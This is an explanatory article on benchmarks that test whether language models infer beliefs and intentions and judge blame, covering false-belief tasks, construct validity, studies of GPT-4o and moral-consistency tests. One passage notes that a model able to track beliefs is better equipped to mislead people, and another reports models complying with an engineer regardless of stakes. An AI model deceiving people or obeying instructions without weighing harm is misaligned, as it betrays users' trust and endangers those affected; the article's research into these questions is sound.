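# Testing whether language models can infer intentions and judge others morally: benchmarks, validity and known failures

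## What these tests ask and where they come from

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. Researchers test whether these models can work out what a person in a story believes, wants or intends, and whether they take those mental states into account when judging the person morally. Many of the tests derive from experiments that psychologists devised for small children in the 1980s, which in turn drew on an experiment with a chimpanzee.

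In a typical story, Rosa might plan to make soup for Karim, who is allergic to peanuts. She keeps a jar of sesame paste at home. While she is out, her flatmate finishes the sesame paste, refills the jar with peanut butter and forgets to tell her. Rosa comes home and stirs some of it into the soup, and Karim ends up in hospital. The test questions might be what Rosa knows about the jar, what she intends when she reaches for it, and whether she is to blame.

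Rosa thinks the jar holds sesame paste, and she means to feed Karim, not to hurt him. Most readers will probably excuse her for that reason, though some may feel she should have smelled the jar, and people also give some weight to how badly things turn out. If Rosa had watched her flatmate refill the jar, the same movements at the stove would look reckless at best and at worst like an attempt to injure a guest. The judgment depends on what Rosa knows and intends, which a camera in the kitchen could not record. Malle and Nelson (2003) observe that people care about what goes on in others' minds both in the courtroom and in daily life.

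### Belief, knowledge, desire, intention, motive

The first two answers depend on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. The phrase comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who used the word "theory" because we can't observe mental states directly and have to infer them, and because we can then use them to predict what another creature will do.

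To believe something is to regard it as true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, add that believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true, which is why Rosa, who wrongly believes that the jar holds sesame paste, adds its contents to the soup. Unlike a belief, knowledge cannot be false, so Rosa cannot know that the jar holds sesame paste. In test stories, knowledge mostly depends on access, meaning whether the character saw the event or heard about it from someone.

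Unlike beliefs, desires can't be true or false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the person takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. An intention requires more than a desire, since a person can want something for years without deciding to do anything about it. According to Malle's *Folk Theory of Mind* (2003), an action is intentional when the agent's intention and decision cause it. There is usually also a motive, the reason the person acted, such as duty, helpfulness, self-interest or hostility. Rosa may be cooking for Karim out of friendship, or because he is her landlord and she is behind with the rent, but in both cases she intends to give him dinner.

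These states are hard to infer separately. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, a reply to Premack and Woodruff, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978) argued that an action shows what someone thinks only if we assume something about what they want, and vice versa. If Rosa wishes Karim well, her reaching for the jar is evidence that she doesn't know about the peanut butter. If she hates him, it suggests that she does. Bennett therefore warned against experiments that attend to one of these factors and leave the other uncontrolled. His warning also applies to stories about intentions written for language models.

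### From a chimpanzee to the false-belief task

Premack and Woodruff's subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the bars or sat behind a box. They froze each tape on its last five seconds and offered Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose. She was right on 21 of 24 trials and made all three errors on the same problem, in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box before moving it.

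Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it. They also set out a rival explanation, which they called associationism. On this view, Sarah recognised a kind of sequence that was familiar from her own reaching and climbing, and picked the photograph that completed it. They admitted that their first experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

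Several commentators saw that people can often predict what someone will do without thinking about that person's beliefs. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and a hungry person comes looking for food. Anyone who knows where the chocolate is can predict from that fact alone that the person will look in the basket. As Bloom and German (2000) retell the argument in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, a sounder test needs a character whose belief differs from reality, so that predicting from the belief gives a different answer than predicting from the facts. Bennett proposed letting the chimpanzee see someone turn a key, or sneak a box away, while the actor isn't looking.

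In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into a children's test, using a design researchers now call unexpected transfer. A boy, Maxi, puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks where he will look. The right answer is the cupboard. A question like this, whose right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief, is called a false-belief question. According to the study's abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

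Wimmer and Perner then asked about intentions, telling the children that the character wanted either to deceive a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Because the character wrongly thinks the object is in its original place, the character will send the friend there and the rival to the other place, where the object really is. Children who had answered the belief question correctly got this right 85% of the time. So children who understood the character's belief could usually work out what that character would say when lying or being honest.

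The best-known version is simpler. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) acted it out with two dolls for a study of autism:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
2. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and hides it in her own box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble.

The experimenter also asks control questions, such as where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to check that a child who answers wrongly hasn't just lost track of the story. Of the 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 chose the basket, as did 12 of the 14 with Down syndrome, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did.

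The other classic design, unexpected contents, needs no story. *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987) was an early study to use it. An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of chocolate sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties, and the experimenter opens the tube to reveal pencils. The experimenter then asks either what another child who hasn't looked inside will think is in the tube, or what the child thought was in it before it was opened. Bloom and German note that younger children typically get even the question about themselves wrong, misreporting a belief they stated moments earlier. *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) approaches this as a question about how children recall their own past beliefs.

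Children usually begin to pass both tasks at around four. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled results from 178 studies. Children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time at 30 months and half the time at 44 months. From about 48 months they did reliably better than chance, and at 56 months the fitted curve reached roughly 75% correct. A child who guesses between two places is right half the time, but children under about three and a half do worse than that because they consistently answer according to the facts.

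Children's performance in these data did not reliably depend on whether the experimenter used a puppet or a real person, moved an object or swapped the contents of a box, or asked where Maxi would look or what he would think. This consistency is a large part of why psychologists took the task seriously. But the data come from children, and researchers cannot assume that a computer program would be equally consistent.

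Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about another person's belief, as in "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket". If Sally peeps through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble to the box, without Anne noticing, Sally will look in the box, but Anne will expect her to look in the basket. To say where Anne expects Sally to look, a child has to distinguish Anne's outdated idea of Sally's belief from what Sally actually believes and where the marble is. Perner and Wimmer (1985), in *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*, tested children aged five to ten on such stories, since this skill seems to develop later than the first-order one. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four layers of this kind were enough to make adults uncomfortable.

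Bloom and German criticized the task even as a test for children. They argued that passing takes more than theory of mind, because the child must follow a plot, remember two locations and avoid answering with the object's actual location. They pointed out that three-year-olds also fail a control task with no false beliefs, in which the child must say what a photograph shows after the scene has been rearranged. They also argued that a child can have theory of mind and still fail the original task. Two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf name it and point to it more often if their parent was absent when it was put there, which suggests some grasp of what the parent knows.

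The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places understanding false belief late in a longer sequence. Western preschoolers first understand that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that someone may not know something, and then that someone may believe something false. A test made up entirely of false-belief questions covers only one step of this sequence.

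### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for measuring what an AI system can do. Each question, together with any story it depends on, is called an item, and the answers that count as correct make up the answer key. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the usual case, in which every question has a single correct response. "Where will Sally look?" fits that description well, but "Is Rosa to blame?" does not clearly fit it, so a benchmark that includes the second question needs some defence of its answer key.

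A raw score is hard to interpret without the chance level and the human baseline. The chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A model that scores 55% on a two-option test is barely better than guessing, and one that scores well below 50% is making a systematic error, as three-year-olds do on false-belief tests. The human baseline is the score of people who answer the same questions. If adults agree with the answer key only 80% of the time, a model's 80% may be as good as the items allow, and the other 20% may be due to flaws in the stories.

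Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, list tests that use multiple choice, true-or-false questions, short answers, sentence completion, longer free text or games in which several programs must cooperate. Free text has no simple chance level, and somebody has to grade it, often by comparison with reference answers. Sarıtaş and colleagues also sort the benchmarks by mental state, under seven headings from child psychology: beliefs, intentions, desires, knowledge, emotions, perceptions and non-literal communication such as irony.

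The systems tested are language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text. Chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model has been trained further to write a chain of thought before it responds. Keller and Eisenmann report that this has improved performance on tasks that involve logic. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that outside researchers can run it on their own machines and examine its internal workings. With a closed model, they can usually do little more than send questions and read replies.

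### Why people want to know, and why the old tests may not tell them

Students already use language models for homework, and a tutor has to find the mistaken belief behind a wrong answer before correcting it. A program that offers counselling has to notice when someone says "I'm fine" without meaning it. An assistant that books a trip or drafts a letter gets instructions that leave out most of the user's purpose. A worried parent and someone planning to hurt a relative may use nearly the same words to ask which medicines are dangerous together. A program that tracks what people believe is also better equipped to mislead them. Keller and Eisenmann recall Wimmer and Perner's observation that deceiving someone means planning for that person to hold a false belief.

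The main worry about the tests is that they were made for children who had never heard of them. A language model has very likely been trained on textbooks, journal articles and web pages that describe Sally's story and give the right answer. Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Keller and Eisenmann think it likely that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained on published sets of these tasks, and researchers have disputed what the early passes by GPT models showed. Control questions catch a child who has forgotten where the marble was, but they don't protect against contamination, because a model that has learned the whole scenario can answer them too.

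Bloom and German held that failing the task tells a researcher little, since a child can fail for many reasons, but that passing is informative. A two-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed, they wrote, "would be big news". This logic, on which the task was built, is weaker for a language model that has learned from the text of the test, because the model could also pass by completing a familiar sequence, as it was trained to do. Premack and Woodruff had to consider the same explanation for the success of their chimpanzee, Sarah.

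Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple training objective does not settle what a system has to learn to meet it. A program might get good at predicting stories partly by keeping track of what the characters believe. Using new stories removes the crudest form of the problem, in which the model recalls an exact passage. But a new story in which someone moves a violin from a wardrobe to a car boot while its owner is at lunch still has the same plot as Sally's.

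## Deciding what a pass would show

Suppose a model reads the violin story and answers that the owner will look in the wardrobe. One researcher might report that the model answered correctly, another that it worked out what the owner believes, and another that it has a theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that much of the dispute over language models comes from researchers meaning different things by "having" a theory of mind.

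### From the right answer to the right method

The weakest claim a tester can make is that the model gives the same answers as people, a standard called behaviour-matching. Hu and colleagues describe the task as inferring the mental state behind an action. When Rosa reaches for the jar, the answer is that she thinks it holds sesame paste. If the model and most people give that answer, the claim holds for that story, however the model got there.

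Computation-matching is more demanding, because the model must also get from the action to the mental state in the way people do. Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication. A program that looks up products in a stored table can give the same answers as someone working with pencil and paper. Whenever it misses one, its owner can add the missing product to the table, and its score will go up although it still can't multiply. (People sometimes use lookup tables too, as they admit.)

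The strongest claim also specifies the shared computation. On this view, people have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and they use it to work backwards from an action to its causes. Psychologists often express this with Bayes' rule, which weighs each possible mental state by how likely it was beforehand and how likely it would make the action. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Rosa's flatmate told her about the peanut butter. The chance that she reaches for the jar is 90% if she hasn't heard, and 10% if she has heard and is fond of Karim. Once we see her reach for it, the probability that she hasn't heard rises from 50% to 90%.

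A model that meets the strongest claim also meets the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Psychologists haven't settled whether people themselves use such a theory. Hu and colleagues mention two alternatives. People may imagine what they would decide in the other person's place, or they may read mental states fairly directly from what they see. If either is right, a model could do exactly what people do without having a theory in this sense.

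### The robot that passes the mirror test

In the mirror test, a researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and places a mirror in front of it. If the child or animal reaches for its own forehead rather than the reflection, the researcher concludes that it recognises itself. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot passes the test, and the engineer announces that either the robot recognises itself or the test never measured self-recognition in people.

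Neither conclusion follows, because the robot passes by using a rule that the engineer wrote for the test, and children may pass in some other way. Michal Kosinski reached a similar either-or conclusion in 2024, after giving 11 language models two kinds of false-belief task. As Hu and colleagues report, GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do, and Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the classic tasks don't measure it in people. But the tasks could measure theory of mind in children and something else in GPT-4. If Sally's story appeared many times in its training data, GPT-4 may have learned something nearly as narrow as the robot's rule.

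According to Hu and colleagues, most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models consists of answers that match people's. Researchers who doubt it have mostly altered a familiar story, for instance by making a mislabelled bag transparent, and taken the model's mistakes as a sign that it wasn't reaching its answers the way people do. Both findings can be right, since a model may match people on familiar stories by a method that fails on altered ones.

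Hu and colleagues favour computation-matching because people use theory of mind in too many situations for anyone to write a test for each. Trying to do so is a bit like listing every multiplication problem. They prefer benchmarks that test a few basic principles in changing circumstances. In AGENT, a benchmark they recommend, a model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test then shows a character going through a hole in a barrier instead of around it.

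### Does the test measure what the tester says it does?

The test has to provide evidence about whichever claim the tester picks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which they can't measure directly as they can height. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to benchmarks for language models and distinguishes several aspects. One is face validity, which false-belief stories have because they look like a reasonable test of theory of mind. Another is content validity, the degree to which a test covers all the important parts of an ability. False-belief stories have less of this, since understanding false belief is only one part of theory of mind.

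Other checks compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of benchmarks for mathematical reasoning. If they all measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and the scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for a different ability (discriminant validity). Similarly, it would be encouraging if models good at false-belief stories were also good at predicting who will fall for a bluff. But if scores on both tests correlated just as strongly with the ability to follow a long recipe, both might mostly measure careful reading.

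Like a child, a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind. Suppose a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model answers that someone looking at the bag will believe the label. The model may be bad at tracking beliefs, or it may not have connected "transparent" with being able to see inside. Hu and colleagues recommend that testers list such extra demands and add control questions for them. Here, a tester could ask the model what is visible through the plastic.

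*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes a way to discuss theory of mind without first deciding whether anything like it exists inside a model. A nomological network is the set of expected relations between an ability and other abilities, and these relations define what the ability's name means. A tester would have to say in advance what else a model with theory of mind should be able to do, and then check. This requires much more evidence than a single score, but the tester doesn't need to know how the model works.

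### Testing GPT-4o for a theory

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, went after the strongest claim. They reasoned that a theory of how minds cause behaviour must have three properties:

- It is coherent if it combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict what someone will do.
- It is abstract if it applies across situations that differ only on the surface.
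- It is consistent if its predictions of actions fit its explanations of them.

They didn't require the theory to be the human one. A model might understand minds in its own way, and a comparison with human answers could miss that.

Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, in November 2024. In the first study, called ContainerWorld, a character named Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box. A covered basket stands in the opposite corner, about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief, possibly false, about what each one holds. Depending on the condition, he likes only apples, only oranges or both. Nine combinations of beliefs, three possible desires and nine combinations of actual contents give 243 conditions. For each, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container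 Jason would open and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

The researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with the choices of several simple rule-based programs. The full program, HumanToM, uses Jason's beliefs, his desires and the cost of walking. The others omit at least one of these factors, and one uses only cost and always picks the box. GPT-4o's predictions matched HumanToM's choices most closely, which suggests that it has a coherent way of predicting actions.

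This was a fairly easy test, because HumanToM picks the box 85% of the time. Jason has a reason to cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does, which happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire. Still, GPT-4o agreed less with the program that always picks the box than with HumanToM, and it correctly chose the basket in some cases.

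The second study set the same problem at a foreign film festival, MovieWorld. The character doesn't speak the local language, so can't easily find out what is showing. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Each may be an action film, a romance or a mixture, and the character again has beliefs and preferences. Every condition in ContainerWorld has a counterpart here, with waiting in place of walking. A model with an abstract theory should therefore give matching answers in the two worlds.

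GPT-4o again agreed best with HumanToM, but less closely than before. Muchovej and colleagues then correlated GPT-4o's answers in one world with its answers in the other. They did this for its predictions of the character's actions, and for its answers when they told it what he did and asked what he believed, liked, or both. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answers in one world perfectly predicted those in the other, and 0 that they didn't help predict them.

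| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The character's action | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| His beliefs | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| His desires | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| His beliefs and desires together | .39 | .20 to .57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o as a whole has no abstract representation of mental states.

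The result for desires is hard to interpret. If Jason thinks the box beside him holds both fruits and opens it, he may like apples, oranges or both, and we can't tell which from his choice. GPT-4o then has to rely on an assumption about what people usually like, which could reasonably differ between oranges and romance films. Waiting another 85 minutes also may not be as much trouble as walking fifty steps, and Muchovej and colleagues suspect that the change from effort to time explains the weaker agreement with HumanToM. They expected correlations close to 1 but report no results from people, so we don't know whether people's answers would correlate that closely.

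GPT-4o might still have had a separate theory for each kind of situation, so the third study looked for consistency within each world. In the stricter test, Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions of actions to calculate what it should infer when it sees an action, then compared this with what it did infer when asked. In the more lenient test, they put the mental state GPT-4o had inferred back into the prediction question. If GPT-4o explains Jason's walk to the basket by saying that he likes oranges and thinks they are only in the basket, it should also predict that someone with that belief and that taste will walk to the basket. A model could pass this test with an odd theory of why people cross rooms, as long as it used the same theory for both questions.

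GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences. The lenient test alone doesn't show this, since a model can miss a perfect score and still be fairly consistent.

OpenAI has released many models since GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expected other language models to do about as badly, because they struggle to recover causes from statistical patterns, but allowed that larger ones might develop a theory. Their study gives good reason to doubt that GPT-4o had one in 2024, but it can't show whether current models do.

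### Moral performance and moral competence

A model that says Rosa isn't to blame may have based its answer on what she knew, or on a learned pattern that people in stories about kitchen accidents usually aren't to blame. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, discuss this problem in a February 2026 paper in *Nature*. In the UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, distinguishes moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that we often explain what people do well by an underlying competence, but a language model's good answers don't show that it has the same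 competence.

Haas and colleagues name three obstacles to testing for competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may be imitating moral reasoning from its training data. That data includes the standard moral dilemmas and experts' commentary on them, so May wants new questions designed to prevent guessing. The paper offers one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

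The answer to a moral question also depends on many considerations. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it's usually fine if it's to keep a party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest writing each question so that testers can change such details. A competent model should excuse Rosa less if she watched her flatmate refill the jar, but its judgment should stay the same if she made stew instead of soup.

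The remaining obstacle is that moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life. May doesn't think a clever test can solve this, and the paper suggests that it might take a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues describe the problem differently, as a model's tendency to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. In that case, a tester would struggle even to identify the model's own verdict.

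May thinks current AI systems lack moral competence, though future ones might have it. Most existing tests weren't designed to detect it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that these tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments, and that match can weaken when the wording changes. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's, though the size of the change varied by model. Even a tester who claims only moral performance, not competence, therefore needs to include newly worded scenarios.

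Some researchers have tried to measure competence more directly. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score how well a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them and combines them into a judgment, using ethicists' answers as the standard. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, use no human standard and test only whether the model's decisions are coherent. They gave nine models simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical leak or answering a bank customer's questions about data. The model's verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes. It may change as the stakes rise, but it shouldn't switch back and forth. The model also shouldn't decide effectively at random, and when everyone affected wants the same thing and the authorities allow it, the model should do it.

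None of the nine models met all these conditions in all three jobs. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. GPT-5.4's rate changed by as much as 97 points. In the bank scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always told the customer what the data policy was, while Kimi K2.6 mostly followed the bank's instruction to send a link. Libert and colleagues gave them almost the same score (0.81 and 0.80 out of 1) because each was fairly consistent.

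A model that fails this badly on rewording is unlikely to be judging by the morally relevant facts. Passing would show less, because in the chemical-leak scenario several of the smaller models scored highly by doing what the engineer asked regardless of the stakes, provided they also got the clear-cut cases right. That policy may be defensible, but it could also come from a habit of obeying engineers. Libert and colleagues therefore present their conditions as a minimum.

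### When reliable behaviour is enough

For many purposes, a tester can reasonably look only at behaviour. A school that wants a program to work out why a pupil keeps getting fractions wrong can try it on thousands of real mistakes. If the program finds the misunderstanding nearly every time, the school has little reason to ask how. Freire and colleagues retell a related point that the philosopher Daniel Dennett made about chess programs. The easiest way to predict such a program is often to say that it "wants" to protect its queen, which works whether or not it wants anything.

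*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes the interpretationist view, held by some philosophers, that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. One could extend this view to theory of mind and say that if we can predict a model's answers well by assuming that it understands other people's beliefs, then it does understand them, whatever method it uses to produce those answers. The prediction would have to succeed in new circumstances too, however, so a few passes on familiar stories wouldn't satisfy an interpretationist either.

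People aren't perfectly consistent either. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment by Strachan and colleagues (2024) in which people also did worse on altered false-belief stories, although they did much better than the models. A critic should find out how many people make mistakes on such stories before taking a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks theory of mind. GPT-4o's correlations between fruit and films need the same comparison with people.

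The case for looking beyond behaviour is strongest when testers cannot try enough of the situations the model will face. The school can collect mistakes with fractions, but a general assistant will be asked about family quarrels, business deals and medical emergencies that no tester thought of. Haas and colleagues argue that moral competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", and Muchovej and colleagues make a similar argument about theory of mind. An assistant may also have to adapt to the person it is talking to, which takes more than predicting what that person will do.

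Whether a mistake should count as a failure also depends on the test's purpose. If a model misjudges what someone believes because it didn't recognize that a bag was transparent, a scientist studying theory of mind should set that mistake aside, but it matters as much as any other to a user who could get hurt.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the answers people give | Answers to new and reworded questions, compared with those of people who got the same questions | A high score on published stories |
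| It reaches them the way people do | Successes and mistakes that follow people's on altered stories, with controls for reading and general knowledge, and evidence from the model's internals | Matching answers on the usual stories |
| It uses a theory of how minds cause behaviour, run in reverse | Predictions and explanations that fit each other and carry over to situations with the same structure; to call the theory human, also people's results on the same tasks | Good predictions in one setting, such as ContainerWorld |
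| It shows moral performance | Acceptable verdicts on new cases, in several wordings and question formats | Agreement with people on well-known dilemmas |
| It shows moral competence | Verdicts that change when morally relevant facts change and stay the same when irrelevant ones do | An acceptable verdict with a plausible explanation, or consistency alone |

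## Writing and scoring questions about beliefs

A program can produce thousands of false-belief stories by filling in a template with names, objects and rooms. It can also work out the right answers if it records what each character has seen. It is harder to make the stories clear enough that careful readers agree with those answers, and to decide how many answers a model must get right to earn credit.

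### Keeping track of who believes what

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, define the rules for such a record formally. Slightly simplified, the program does the following after every event in the story:

1. Update the world, for instance by recording that the violin is now in the chest.
2. List everyone who saw the event or heard about it.
3. Update the beliefs of everyone on the list.
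4. For every two people on the list, update what each thinks the other believes.
5. Leave all other beliefs as they were.

In symbols, let W be the people on the list, B(p) the place where person p thinks the violin is, and B(p, q) the place where p thinks q thinks it is. When someone moves the violin to x, B(p) becomes x for everyone in W, and B(p, q) becomes x only if both p and q are in W. Step 5 produces false beliefs because anyone who misses an event keeps the old belief.

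Suppose Mira, Tom and Lena are in a practice room, and a violin is on the piano. Mira puts it in the wardrobe and goes to lunch. Tom moves it to a chest while Lena watches. After Lena goes home, Tom moves the violin to a locker. He then texts Mira to tell her where it is.

| Event | Where the violin is | Mira's belief | Tom's belief | Lena's belief | What Lena thinks Mira believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
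| Start | Piano | Piano | Piano | Piano | Piano |
| Mira puts it away | Wardrobe | Wardrobe | Wardrobe | Wardrobe | Wardrobe |
| Tom moves it, Lena watches | Chest | Wardrobe | Chest | Chest | Wardrobe |
| Tom moves it alone | Locker | Wardrobe | Locker | Chest | Wardrobe |
| Tom texts Mira | Locker | Locker | Locker | Chest | Wardrobe |

The program can now read the answers to several kinds of question off the last row, and one more off the first:

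- Reality: where is the violin now? In the locker.
- Memory: where was it at the beginning? On the piano.
- False belief: where will Lena look for it? In the chest.
- True belief: where will Mira look for it? In the locker.
- Second-order belief: where does Lena think Mira will look for it? In the wardrobe.

To be correct, the last answer has to take into account that Lena saw Mira put the violin in the wardrobe and that Lena doesn't know about the text. A model that gives the violin's real location, Lena's own belief or Mira's belief will get it wrong.

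The reality and memory questions are controls like those in the children's tests. The question about Mira is a true-belief control, because it asks about a character who knows the truth. A model that answers as if everyone who leaves the room is mistaken will get this question wrong, even though it gets the one about Lena right. A second version of the story, in which Lena stays until the end and sees the violin go into the locker, would be a more closely matched control.

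The rule assumes that people believe what they are told and don't guess at events they missed. A real Lena might suspect that Tom would text Mira. The rule also assumes that people in the same room notice each other watching. Sclar, Yu and colleagues' program can break this last assumption by having a character watch through a security camera or miss an event while looking at a phone. If Lena had secretly watched Tom through the window, she would know about the locker, but Tom would still think she believed the violin was in the chest.

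The record grows quickly as the questions nest more beliefs. Five characters have five first-order beliefs about the violin, 20 second-order beliefs and 320 fourth-order beliefs ("Ana thinks that Ben thinks that Cleo thinks that Dev thinks...").

The same rule can also help a model answer. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, built a system that reads a story and records each character's beliefs. If the question were where Lena thinks Mira will look for the violin, the system would give the model only the sentences that match what Lena thinks Mira believes, and ask where the violin is. With this help, an early GPT-3 model's average score on a belief benchmark called ToMi rose by 38 percentage points to 92%. But the system tracked the beliefs, so the model only had to find an object in a shorter story.

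### ToMi and the trouble with pantries

Matthew Le and two colleagues published ToMi in 2019. *TimeToM* (2024) describes it as a close imitation of the Sally and Anne story. One character moves some celery from a basket to a box, and another either stays in the room or leaves before the move. There are two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. ToMi added distracting characters and sentences to an earlier set of generated stories and varied the order of events, so that models couldn't rely on a fixed pattern.

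Sclar, Kumar and colleagues found that the objects and containers in a ToMi story can affect the answer, although the program that wrote the stories picked them at random on the assumption that they wouldn't. In one story, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. In a small human study, 80% of answers agreed with the key when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry, presumably because pantries are usually in or near kitchens, where Ethan had gone.

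To get the official answer, a reader has to infer that the basket is in the front yard, since Oliver is there and takes something out of it. A model that answers "pantry" may therefore have understood the story as most people would. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues fixed such stories by adding sentences that give each container's location.

Randomly generated stories also produce very few useful questions. Sclar, Yu and colleagues made random stories from ToMi's basic actions, which are entering a room, leaving it and moving an object. Depending on the number of people and moves, only 5% to 9% of the questions had an answer that differed from the object's real location. A model that ignored the characters' beliefs and always gave the real location would have scored over 90%. Benchmark writers therefore have to choose stories deliberately and report scores on false-belief questions separately.

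### Adding controls, layers and harder stories

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) designed a template for writing stories with more variety and better controls. It has slots for a character's situation, desire, action and belief, and for an event that changes the situation. GPT-4 filled the slots with sentences, which the researchers combined into 25 versions of each of 200 scenarios. The resulting benchmark, BigToM, has 5,000 questions.

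In one scenario, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Because the two versions differ in a single sentence, a change in the model's answer is good evidence that it used that sentence. Another control replaces the swap with a musician starting to play, which shouldn't affect what Noor believes is in the jug.

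For their main results, Gandhi and colleagues gave credit for a false-belief version only if the model also got the true-belief version right. A model that overlooked the swap would say "oat milk" both times and be right in the false-belief version only by accident. A model that guessed would get both versions right 25% of the time, and one that always said the character was mistaken would never get both right.

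When asked what Noor believed, in stories that didn't state her initial belief, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly 97% of the time. When it had to infer a belief from an action, it got both versions right for 40% of pairs. Scoring the versions separately would have made it look better, with 86% for true beliefs and 53% for false ones. People also found these questions hard, scoring 82% and 72% respectively.

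One of the backward questions concerns Mei, a pearl diver. An octopus opens an oyster, revealing that it is empty, and Mei then dives down to collect it. The answer marked correct is that she believes it contains a pearl. That follows only if a pearl is all she wants, but she may want the oyster itself. Bennett warned about this sort of unchecked assumption.

BigToM's method is inexpensive, but somebody has to check the results. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the stories contained commonsense errors. GPT-4 might have an advantage on stories it had written, but they found that it scored about as well on a set written by Claude 2. For *Jev-ToM* (2026), Chung, Chan and colleagues discarded 50 of the 1,250 BigToM questions they had collected because the stories left out the event that the answer depended on.

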